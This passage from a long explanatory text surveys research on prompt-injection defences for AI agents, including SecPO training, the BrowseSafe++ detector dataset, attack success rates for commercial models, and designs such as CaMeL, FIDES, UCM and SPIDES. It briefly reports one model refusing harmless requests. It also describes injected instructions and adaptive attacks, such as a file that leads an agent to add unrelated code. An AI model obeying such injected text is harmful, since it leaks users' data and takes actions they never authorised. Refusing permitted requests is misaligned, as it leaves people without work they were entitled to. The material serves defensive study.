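Ideally, a model trained on the instruction hierarchy described earlier would follow an instruction in outside text only when it agreed with what the user wanted. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a narrower goal, which is to train the model to carry out the user's task as if the injected text were not there. They build on Meta-SecAlign, which some of them developed, and try to correct two faults in it.

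One fault is in the formula that training minimises. Both methods train on attacked inputs, each paired with a good response that answers the user and a bad one that follows the injection. Training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely, while keeping the model close to the original so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. Meta-SecAlign compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the attacked input. Because that behaviour is insecure, keeping the new model close to it limits how much training can improve security.

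Chen, Peng and colleagues imagined an ideal model that responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one. No such model exists, but its behaviour on the training examples is known, because the researchers made each attacked input by adding text to a clean one. They only have to run the original model on the clean version. The formula is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean)) − log (π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean))])

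Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the comparison. Meta-SecAlign's formula differs only in having "attacked" where SecPO's has "clean".

For example, suppose the original model is nine times as likely to give the bad response as the good one on an attacked page, but 999 times as likely to give the good response on the clean page. After some training, the new model is nine times as likely to give the good response on the attacked page. Under Meta-SecAlign's formula, this is an 81-fold improvement on the original. Under SecPO's formula, the same model is still short of its target by a factor of 111, so training continues to adjust it strongly on that example. The gap between the two formulas is greatest for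 inputs where the injection changed the original model's preference most.

The other fault was that Meta-SecAlign trained on weak attacks made from a fixed template. SecPO instead used one model to propose attacks and another to score how far the model in training obeyed them. It made 240 attempts for each example and kept the best. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then reused the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight processors.

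### Security and usefulness after training

The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B. The adaptive attacks come from a search method that Nasr and colleagues had used, and the training attacks come from a different one. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts works.

| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, instruction-following tasks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
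| Adaptive attacks, instruction-following tasks | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive attacks, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Fixed attacks, 1,838 varied agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary performance, average of six benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO perform about equally well against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but very differently against adaptive ones. Some adaptive attacks succeed even against SecPO, which had a 0% attack success rate in the fixed test. Both changes to the method helped. On the instruction-following tasks, stronger training attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new formula cut it to 13.3%.

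The training barely lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks. SecPO also matched the original model, at 71.7%, on tasks where the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads. The agent had learned to ignore commands in outside text but still use the facts in it. In one task, the user asked it to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and to buy another pair if the rating was below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and ordered a better pair.

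The attacks that still worked tended to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a user asked the model to repair some software, and a file in the project said that the tests also required an unrelated piece of code. The model made the repair and added the code. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on the varied agent tasks, the agent also finished the work the user had asked for, so the user might notice nothing wrong. The new training did raise the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90.

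SecPO also assumes that the software tells the model which text to trust. Chen, Peng and colleagues excluded cases in which the user wants the model to follow some outside instructions, such as a supplier's ordering instructions, and describe reliable behaviour in those cases as an unsolved problem. They also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning in their main experiments, so the results may not apply directly to models that reason before they act.

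### BrowseSafe++ and attacks from real websites

Detectors have a similar weakness if their developers train and test them on invented attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its attacks from pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier or a search for typical phrases first picked out pages, and three AI models then voted on whether each one contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. The researchers replaced private details on the pages but left the injections unchanged. Several of them work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet.

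The resulting dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of an attacked page and a copy without the injection. In 32,187 pairs the injections come from live websites, and the rest come from BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark. Because the two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, a detector can't learn to tell them apart by topic or layout, as it might if it were trained on unrelated safe and hostile pages.

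Every page comes in four formats because AI browsers do not all read pages the same way: HTML (the page's code), Markdown, the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers produce for screen readers) and a screenshot. The researchers trained two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for the three text formats and one for screenshots. They also asked general-purpose models to detect the attacks. Half the test pages contain attacks and half are clean, so the share of attacks missed can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

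| Detector | Format | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | About 2% | 1.35% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | About 6% | 7.40% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | About 8% | 5.77% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | About 7% | 6.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | About 3% | 14.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | About 20% | 4.03% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | About 17% | 28.08% |

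GPT-6 Astra missed few attacks but flagged one clean page in seven, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed more attacks but flagged fewer clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard did well on both measures and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. However, it had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

The format also affected which attacks a detector caught. Across the models, Markdown made explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions only slightly harder to detect, but it cut detection by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some less obvious types, such as false claims about which tools the agent has. Both versions contained the full injection, so the difference came from the surrounding format.

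The pages and injections cover dozens of languages, although most are in English. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The main results do not break detection rates down by language, so a good overall score could hide poor performance in a rare language.

Each injection from a live website also has a date, which shows how attacks change. Injections that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the total in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. During 2026 the researchers found 133 new combinations of attack type, goal and position on the page. Developers can train a detector on older attacks and test it on later ones, which is a harder and more realistic test than a random split.

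The collection includes an injection only if the original classifier or phrase search flagged the page. Attacks that escaped both are missing, so the true share of missed attacks on the web could be higher than the share in the table.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

A model that detects an injection when asked to look for one may still follow it during a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in both situations and recorded 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection. In 74% of these, the model had flagged the page in the detection test. This is one reason to run a detector as a separate step before the assistant starts work.

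The researchers tested that arrangement by placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received only a notice that the page was blocked. The attacker started with a real injection and could revise it after each failure, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
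| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the original attacked pages. It slowed an adaptive attacker but rarely stopped one who kept trying, so a fixed test would overstate its protection. Nearly all the successful attacks were on pages the detector had let through. It also blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent failed more of its ordinary tasks.

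### False alarms when hostile pages are rare

Equal numbers of attacked and clean pages make a test efficient, but a user's browsing is nothing like that. The chance that a flagged page is really hostile depends on how common hostile pages are:

P(hostile | flagged) = (caught × hostile) / (caught × hostile + false alarms × clean)

In its best result, the detector BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 98% of hostile pages and 1.35% of clean ones. If one page in 1,000 is hostile, then among 100,000 pages it would catch 98 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 1,349 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

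Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, scanning a million pages would produce about eight correct alarms and 13,500 false ones. Most of the injections they found were harmless to users, so alarms about real danger would be even rarer.

To build BrowseSafe++, researchers used a classifier and phrase searches to find pages that might contain injections. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 pages remained, and three models confirmed an injection on only 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. Some of the original searches were deliberately broad, so the unconfirmed share is not the false-alarm rate of a finished product.

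An employee whose assistant opened 100 clean HTML pages a day would see one or two false alarms with BrowseSafe-Guard as the detector, and about 14 with GPT-6 Astra. She would lose useful information if the assistant blocked every flagged page, but if it asked her what to do each time, she would soon learn that continuing was nearly always right.

Raising the score at which the detector flags a page reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. At a higher threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarm rate on Markdown fell from 7.40% to 0.88%, while the share of attacks it missed rose from about 6% to about 16%. The right threshold depends on what the assistant is about to do. A company might accept more false alarms before the assistant sends a payment than before it summarises a news article, where a false alarm is mostly a nuisance.

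### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker needs only one success, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts would probably fail against someone who could try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, so a total calculated as if they were can be too high or too low. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which improves later attempts. Without a detector, the attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 4% of the time at first. At that rate, eight independent attempts would produce at least one success about 28% of the time, but the measured figure was 79%.

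Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason each time. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Apparently, every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others one soon succeeded. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, so further attempts would not raise the rate.

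The number of attempts a real attacker can make is hard to estimate. The employee might notice 100 strange emails, and the attacker would not see how her assistant handled each one. But anyone can open an account with a public assistant, practise on it, and send only the email that worked.

### Published results for commercial models

Anthropic reported that the largest safety gains in its Claude Opus 5 agents were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

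A broader test by the security company Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's report on Fable 5, says that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The risk these figures imply depends on whether they count single attempts or whole scenarios. If each independent attempt had a 0.41% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 56%.

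Safeguards outside the model also affect the results. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques, first with the model alone, then with the old safeguards, then with improved ones. A company that uses the same model in its own software may not have those safeguards. Edelman and colleagues' test of Opus 5, which left out a real tool's filtering, found a much higher rate, 29.7%. That test also differed in other ways, so it does not contradict the 0% result, but it shows that readers can learn little about a model in general from a single figure.

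Independent tests allow some comparison between companies. The table shows four of the seven agents that Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked with the method they used on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, all without BrowseSafe-Guard. Attacks aimed to change the agent's answer or something in the simulated accounts, such as a file or message.

| Model | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, up to 64 attempts | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change accounts |
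|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 was the most resistant to the original injections, but Claude Sonnet 5 was far more resistant once the attacker could adapt. Both models were much better at avoiding harmful actions than at keeping a false statement out of an answer. A wrong answer can still be costly if an employee relies on it to choose a supplier.

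In the SecPO researchers' AgentDojo test, adaptive attacks with up to 800 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of cases (9 of 80). These attacks had to make the agent use a tool, which may partly explain why the rate is so much lower than 65%. The small SecPO model's rate of 8.8% (7 of 80) is not clearly better, because the difference is only two cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse than both, at 90%.

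These figures all predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they may overstate the risk with the newest models. Chen, Peng and colleagues note the substantial progress reported in recent announcements, including those for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. They do not think the problem is solved, partly because some of the improvement comes with worse performance on ordinary tasks. In their test of changing plans, Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they found that much of the shortfall came from refusing harmless requests.

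They also expect attackers to rely less on commands and more on misleading information, like the false facts planted in assistants' memories. A false bug report could lead an agent to decide on its own to download a particular package. Developers would have trouble even defining the correct behaviour, since the same report could fool a careful person.

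## Can a system limit the harm when the model is deceived?

Training and detection are meant to stop attackers from deceiving the model. Another approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and to use ordinary software to limit what the assistant can do next. If text on a supplier's page leads the model into trying to send last year's quotation to a stranger, software that checks every outgoing message can still block it. The software applies the same rule however the attacker words the page. Rahman and Kim's list of permitted destinations and their separate planner and reader both worked this way.

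Most research since 2023 has been about making such rules precise enough to stop the leak while still letting the assistant answer the supplier.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees text from strangers. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the employee asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works like this:

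1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores the text in a variable (a named container), and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever is in that variable.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, which the controller stores in a second variable.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show the employee the second variable.

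A hostile instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary but cannot make the system open another file or send a message. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the summary of a hostile email to trick the employee into copying private data to an outside site herself.

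### CaMeL and the corrupted address

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes could make it return a different one. The assistant would follow this plan but send the document to the attacker.

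DeepMind's system, CaMeL, checks the data used in each step as well as the choice of steps. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program written in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In the example, it records that the address came from the meeting notes. A policy can then allow the assistant to send mail to a known address, but require the user's approval for an unfamiliar one.

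CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities, the term Hardy used for his solution to the confused deputy problem. The quarantined model only extracts information, so it can be smaller than the privileged one and might run on the user's own computer, which would keep her mail away from the company that runs the larger model.

The DeepMind researchers do not consider prompt injection solved. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies.

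### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data by how far it is trusted and who may read it, and enforces rules on where the data may go and what it may influence. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI assistants through a Microsoft system called FIDES.

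Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both documents.

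Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two policies. The first permits an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second permits data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. FIDES can also check the parts of a call separately. When the assistant sends a message, for instance, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but allow the message to contain text from the web.

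Both CaMeL and FIDES implement Willison's two-model pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). FIDES adds more flexible ways to hide and reveal data. It puts a tool's result in a variable only if showing it to the main model would make the labels on the model's context stricter, so the model can still read trusted results and plan from them. FIDES also takes account of how much information an answer can carry. A policy may allow the model to act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document, because the answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for an instruction, while free text could contain a new attack.

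FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it enforced suitable policies. Without them, attacks succeeded against FIDES and the other designs tested, so hiding data from the main model was not enough by itself. FIDES also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, by 8% on average with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1.

Costa and colleagues prove that the system can prevent direct flows of confidential data, but not indirect ones. Suppose the employee tells her assistant to invite a supplier to bid only if the project's budget is above a certain sum. The invitation need not mention the budget, but a supplier who knew the rule could learn something about the budget from being invited. Costa and colleagues chose not to try blocking such clues because doing so would rule out too many ordinary actions.

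### Why web pages are harder to protect

FIDES works best with tools that have one clear purpose and return data with a known source. A mail tool, for example, can report who sent each message. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a browser meets neither condition. A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card, all from one origin. A click may follow a link or delete an account, and the software cannot determine which beforehand. Three earlier systems each dealt with part of this problem.

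SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in June with their study of how AI browsers carry data between sites, records the origin of the text the assistant reads on each page. Before the assistant types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's and asks the user to approve the action if any differ.

It is hard to work out where text came from once the model has rewritten it. Labelling everything with every site the assistant has visited would be safe, but would produce constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead asks the model which earlier data it used. Answers from GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 for overlap with the correct set of origins, where 1 is a perfect match, even with data from ten sites.

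On SOPBench, the study's benchmark of imitation websites, SOPGuard reduced forbidden transfers to zero. It made tasks take 2% to 6% longer and did not measurably reduce the number completed. However, part of the protection still depends on a model that an attacker may have deceived. The researchers tested attacks that were also designed to make the model name the wrong source, and the automated ones raised the failure rate slightly.

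*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controls the requests that the browser sends to websites. A request usually has a fixed meaning, such as placing an order or adding a member to a project, while the click that produces it does not. The system relies on each website to publish a list that matches requests to actions. A model that sees the user's task but no web pages selects the permissions the task needs from a set written in advance. The user confirms them, and the browser blocks all other requests.

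To test ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They wrote scripts that tried to carry out 12 harmful actions, such as deleting a project, on GitLab, a site for software projects. The user's task required only reading and writing comments, so ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load with ceLLMate. In a separate test, three leading models chose the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks in each category.

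But ceLLMate does not check why the assistant makes a permitted request or what the request contains. If the user allows the assistant to post comments, an attacker can make it post a comment containing a secret. Meng and colleagues point out that a rule allowing purchases under $50 would permit two purchases of $49, so ceLLMate can also limit how many times an action may occur.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that replaces each part of a web page that strangers may have written, such as a review or comment, with a numbered placeholder. The main model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or one of at most ten options, so it cannot carry an instruction.

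The researchers strengthened existing attacks on GitLab users and tried them on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions, and never with UCM. On ten websites built for the study, UCM did not reduce how many tasks the agent completed, but it raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, the agent could not do some tasks that needed free text, such as naming a project's main contributors, unless the user approved the text first.

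UCM blocks instructions from strangers but not false information from them. If the assistant has to find one project in a list of hidden names, an attacker's project could trick the quarantined model into answering "yes" instead of "no". The assistant would then invite a colleague to the wrong project. The CaMeL paper had already described the same problem with Bob's address.

### How SPIDES decides what the model may see

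SPIDES, published in October by researchers at Microsoft and other institutions, applies the full set of FIDES labels to web pages. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and the list must include every site where she has an account. Those operators label the elements of their pages, such as headings, reviews and account details. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

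Each element has an integrity label, I, and a set of permitted readers, R. The readers can include the user and any number of websites, identified by origin. If the operator can vouch for an element's content, it marks the element as trusted. A price would normally be trusted and public. The user's address might also be trusted, but readable only by her and the shop.

The model's context has the same two labels, which reflect everything the model has seen. It starts as trusted and public. When the agent opens a page, SPIDES compares each element with the context, and replaces the element with a variable if either of these conditions is true:

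- the context is trusted and the element is untrusted;
- the context's reader set is not a subset of R, meaning that someone who may receive information from the context may not read the element.

The agent can then work with the hidden element in two ways. It can ask a quarantined model to process it, for example to summarise a review. The result goes into a new variable, which the agent can show to the user without reading it. Or the agent can reveal the element, which makes the context's labels stricter:

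- if the element is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted;
- the context's new reader set is the old one ∩ R.

These changes last for the rest of the task, because the software cannot make a model forget what it has read.

### The two rules for actions

Before the agent acts, SPIDES checks the labels of the context and of any variables used in the action. It has two rules:

- Trusted action: nothing untrusted has influenced the call. Both the context and the data in the call must be trusted.
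- Permitted flow: the destination may read the data. The destination site must be in the reader set of the context and of every variable in the call.

The agent may click, submit a form or open a page on a trusted site only if the action is trusted, because the user may be signed in there and a click could spend her money. Calls that only send data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, need to satisfy just one of the rules, as do clicks on untrusted sites, where she should have no account to misuse. If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. The agent may always look at a page but may never run its own code there, because SPIDES could not predict the effects.

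Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page showing earphones for £79, a customer review and the last digits of a saved payment card. The name and price are trusted and public. The review contains a hostile instruction and is untrusted. The card details are trusted, but only the user and the shop may read them. An agent without protection would see all of this. With SPIDES, it first sees the name and price, with variables in place of the review and the card details.

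What the agent can do next depends on what it reveals. The table applies the two rules to the page.

| What the agent has revealed | Context label | Clicking "buy" in the shop | Typing what it knows into a form on an untrusted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Trusted, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card | Trusted, readable by the user and the shop | Allowed | Allowed |
| The review | Untrusted, public | Needs approval | Allowed |
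| Both | Untrusted, readable by the user and the shop | Needs approval | Needs approval |

If the employee asks for the earphones at the listed price, the agent can buy them without reading the review. If she wants them only if the latest review is good, the agent will probably have to reveal the review, and SPIDES will then ask her before the purchase. The agent could also put the card variable into a form without revealing it, but SPIDES would still check the card's label and apply its rules.

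In the second row, SPIDES lets the agent type card details into a site that has no permission to read them, because nothing hostile has influenced the decision and SPIDES therefore treats the action as what the user wants. This lets her send her own data to a new site without a confirmation each time. However, SPIDES protects her against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes, such as typing her card details into the wrong form.

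### Results on MicroNet

No existing benchmark had both labelled pages and legitimate tasks that move data between sites, so Zverev and colleagues built one called MicroNet. Its linked websites include a shop, a social network and a search engine, and 16 of the 28 are on the user's trusted list. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are designed to steal private data and half to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The hostile content comes from attackers' own websites, posts on trusted sites, and frames such as advertisements.

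The researchers ran each test five times on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time against SPIDES, 4.6% to 6.8% against UCM and 53.2% to 73.2% against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The published results imply a success rate of about 57% to 96% with no defence.

These figures are based on the assumption that the main model obeys every hostile instruction it reads. In 50 of the 56 attacks, the hostile content is an instruction, and as soon as it reached the main model, the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted. Adaptive attacks still get past trained models often enough to make this a sensible way to test the surrounding software. In ordinary use, however, success rates would be lower for any defence that lets the model see hostile text, because the model would sometimes ignore the instruction.

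The 0% result also follows largely from the design. When an action breaks its rules, SPIDES either blocks it or refers it to the user, and the simulated user refused every request that an attacker had influenced. An attack could therefore succeed only through a gap in the rules or a fault in the software. Neither appeared in the test, which is useful evidence that the system works as intended, but testing more wordings of the same attacks would add little to it.

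SOPGuard's rate is high partly because it was built to control data that crosses between sites, and 26 of the 56 attacks stayed within one site. In one of these, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. With SOPGuard, the address leaked in all 25 runs because it was never transferred between sites. SPIDES prevented the leak every time. Its permitted-flow rule let the agent type the address into the profile, because both belonged to the same site, but SPIDES blocked the click needed to save the change because the context was no longer trusted.

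The result was the opposite for a legitimate task, in which the agent had to take a product's name from one site to another to check whether a discount was genuine. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES did so in only four.

UCM blocked all the attacks that used instructions. The other six attacks planted false data that the agent needed for its task, and between 43% and 63% of these succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers also built an extended version, UCM+, whose quarantined model can write free text that stays hidden from the main model. UCM+ and SPIDES both blocked every attack.

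The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed, calculated from the published results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |

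SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of tasks. It made the two GPT models and Sonnet somewhat less useful, but not the two Opus models. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some of Opus's responses to documents containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the documents from the main model.

UCM did much worse here than in its own study, where it preserved the agent's usefulness on the custom websites. Those tasks suited UCM better, because half required no untrusted content and most of the rest had answers that its quarantined model could give. Zverev helped develop both UCM and SPIDES, and MicroNet was designed around the kind of labels SPIDES uses, so the ranking might change again on other researchers' tasks.

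SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When every defence had to give the same guarantees and could request up to eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. It also roughly doubled the estimated cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

UCM+ stopped every attack and required no approvals, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES. On GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, UCM+ completed about 70% and SPIDES 77%. The main model in UCM+ can never read a hidden value, so it cannot always choose an action that depends on one. A company that doubts its employees will read approval requests carefully might reasonably prefer UCM+.

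### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantees depend on website operators labelling their pages correctly. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element without a label as trusted and public. If a shop adds a box for customer questions without labelling it, the agent will read strangers' text as if the shop had written it. If the shop forgets to label an address, the agent may send it anywhere. MicroNet's labels were correct, so the test did not measure the effect of labelling mistakes.

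Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one wrong label. In their GitLab test, they marked a single element containing the attack as trusted, and the success rate rose from 0% to 6%. This was close to the 8% for a simple warning and below the 17% for no defence. The wrong label removed the guarantee and left the user relying on the model's judgement. The agent's instructions still included a warning about hostile content, which may have helped.

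If a site's operators do not label the untrusted parts of its pages, software could do it for them. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of pages with the text removed, so that no hostile wording could influence it, and asked which parts strangers might have written. It found all the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. That might be good enough as an extra precaution, but it could not guarantee protection.

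A mistake in the user's list of trusted sites could be just as serious. If she has an account with a small supplier and leaves its site off the list, SPIDES treats her order history as public and handles clicks there as if they could not use her account. A hostile page could then get the agent to place an order without her approval. If she adds a dishonest site to the list, its operator can mark hostile text as trusted. Public databases of reputable sites could provide a starting list, but they would not show where she has accounts.

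Zverev and colleagues also assume an ideal user, who approves every legitimate request and refuses every hostile one. Real users tire of such requests and make mistakes. If an agent asks to make a purchase after reading a hostile review, its request may look exactly like one made after reading an honest review. To tell them apart, the user would need to know what had influenced the agent.

Finally, SPIDES identifies readers by website, so it cannot distinguish between people who use the same site. The employee's mail service is allowed to read all her messages, so the permitted-flow rule lets the agent copy a confidential message into a draft addressed to a stranger. The only remaining protection is that the agent needs approval before clicking "send". SPIDES is designed on the assumption that typing alone has no serious effect, but some sites save or share text as the user types it. In a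 shared document that updates this way, a stranger with access could read the copied text before anyone clicked anything.

Even if all these assumptions hold, an attacker can corrupt the assistant's answers. SPIDES lets the quarantined model's summary of a supplier's reviews go straight to the employee, and a hostile review could make that summary false. The software would stop the agent from placing an order based on the summary, but the employee might rely on it and place the order herself.

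## What can vendors, employers and users do now?

Designs such as SPIDES are still research, and the assistants people use today have cruder controls. Some limit the private data an assistant can reach, the untrusted text it reads or the ways it can send data out. Others make it ask a person before it acts. All of these controls make the assistant somewhat less useful.

### Which sites Chrome's agent can use

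Google designed the agent in Chrome to keep two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on either list, but can click and type only on pages from the second. Before the agent visits a new origin, another model checks whether the task requires the visit. That model is never given the content of web pages, so a hostile page cannot instruct it directly.

If the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's page, her mail service should be on neither list, so hidden text telling the agent to open her inbox should fail. If she asks the agent to compare the new price with last year's quotation, it has to read her mail. It still does not need to type on the supplier's site, so it should not be able to enter the quotation into a form there.

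Parker explains that Chrome's first version of this design tracked only the second list, while Google learned how the limits affected real tasks. This may be why Gemini could read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. They also thought it unclear how Chrome judges which sites are relevant, or how well that judgement resists hostile input. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the limit on sites again but does not mention a separate list for reading.

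Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, which shields it from hostile text but leaves it little information to judge by. For example, a message to the supplier matches a request to reply to the supplier, even if the address is wrong. Chrome also has a fixed rule that it opens web addresses written by the model only if they are already known to be public.

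According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome's agent may hand the task over to the user when it needs to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask before it sends messages, submits forms or opens sites with sensitive financial or health data. Google still calls the feature experimental, and users can turn it off in Chrome's settings.

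### Blocked sites and permissions in Claude for Chrome

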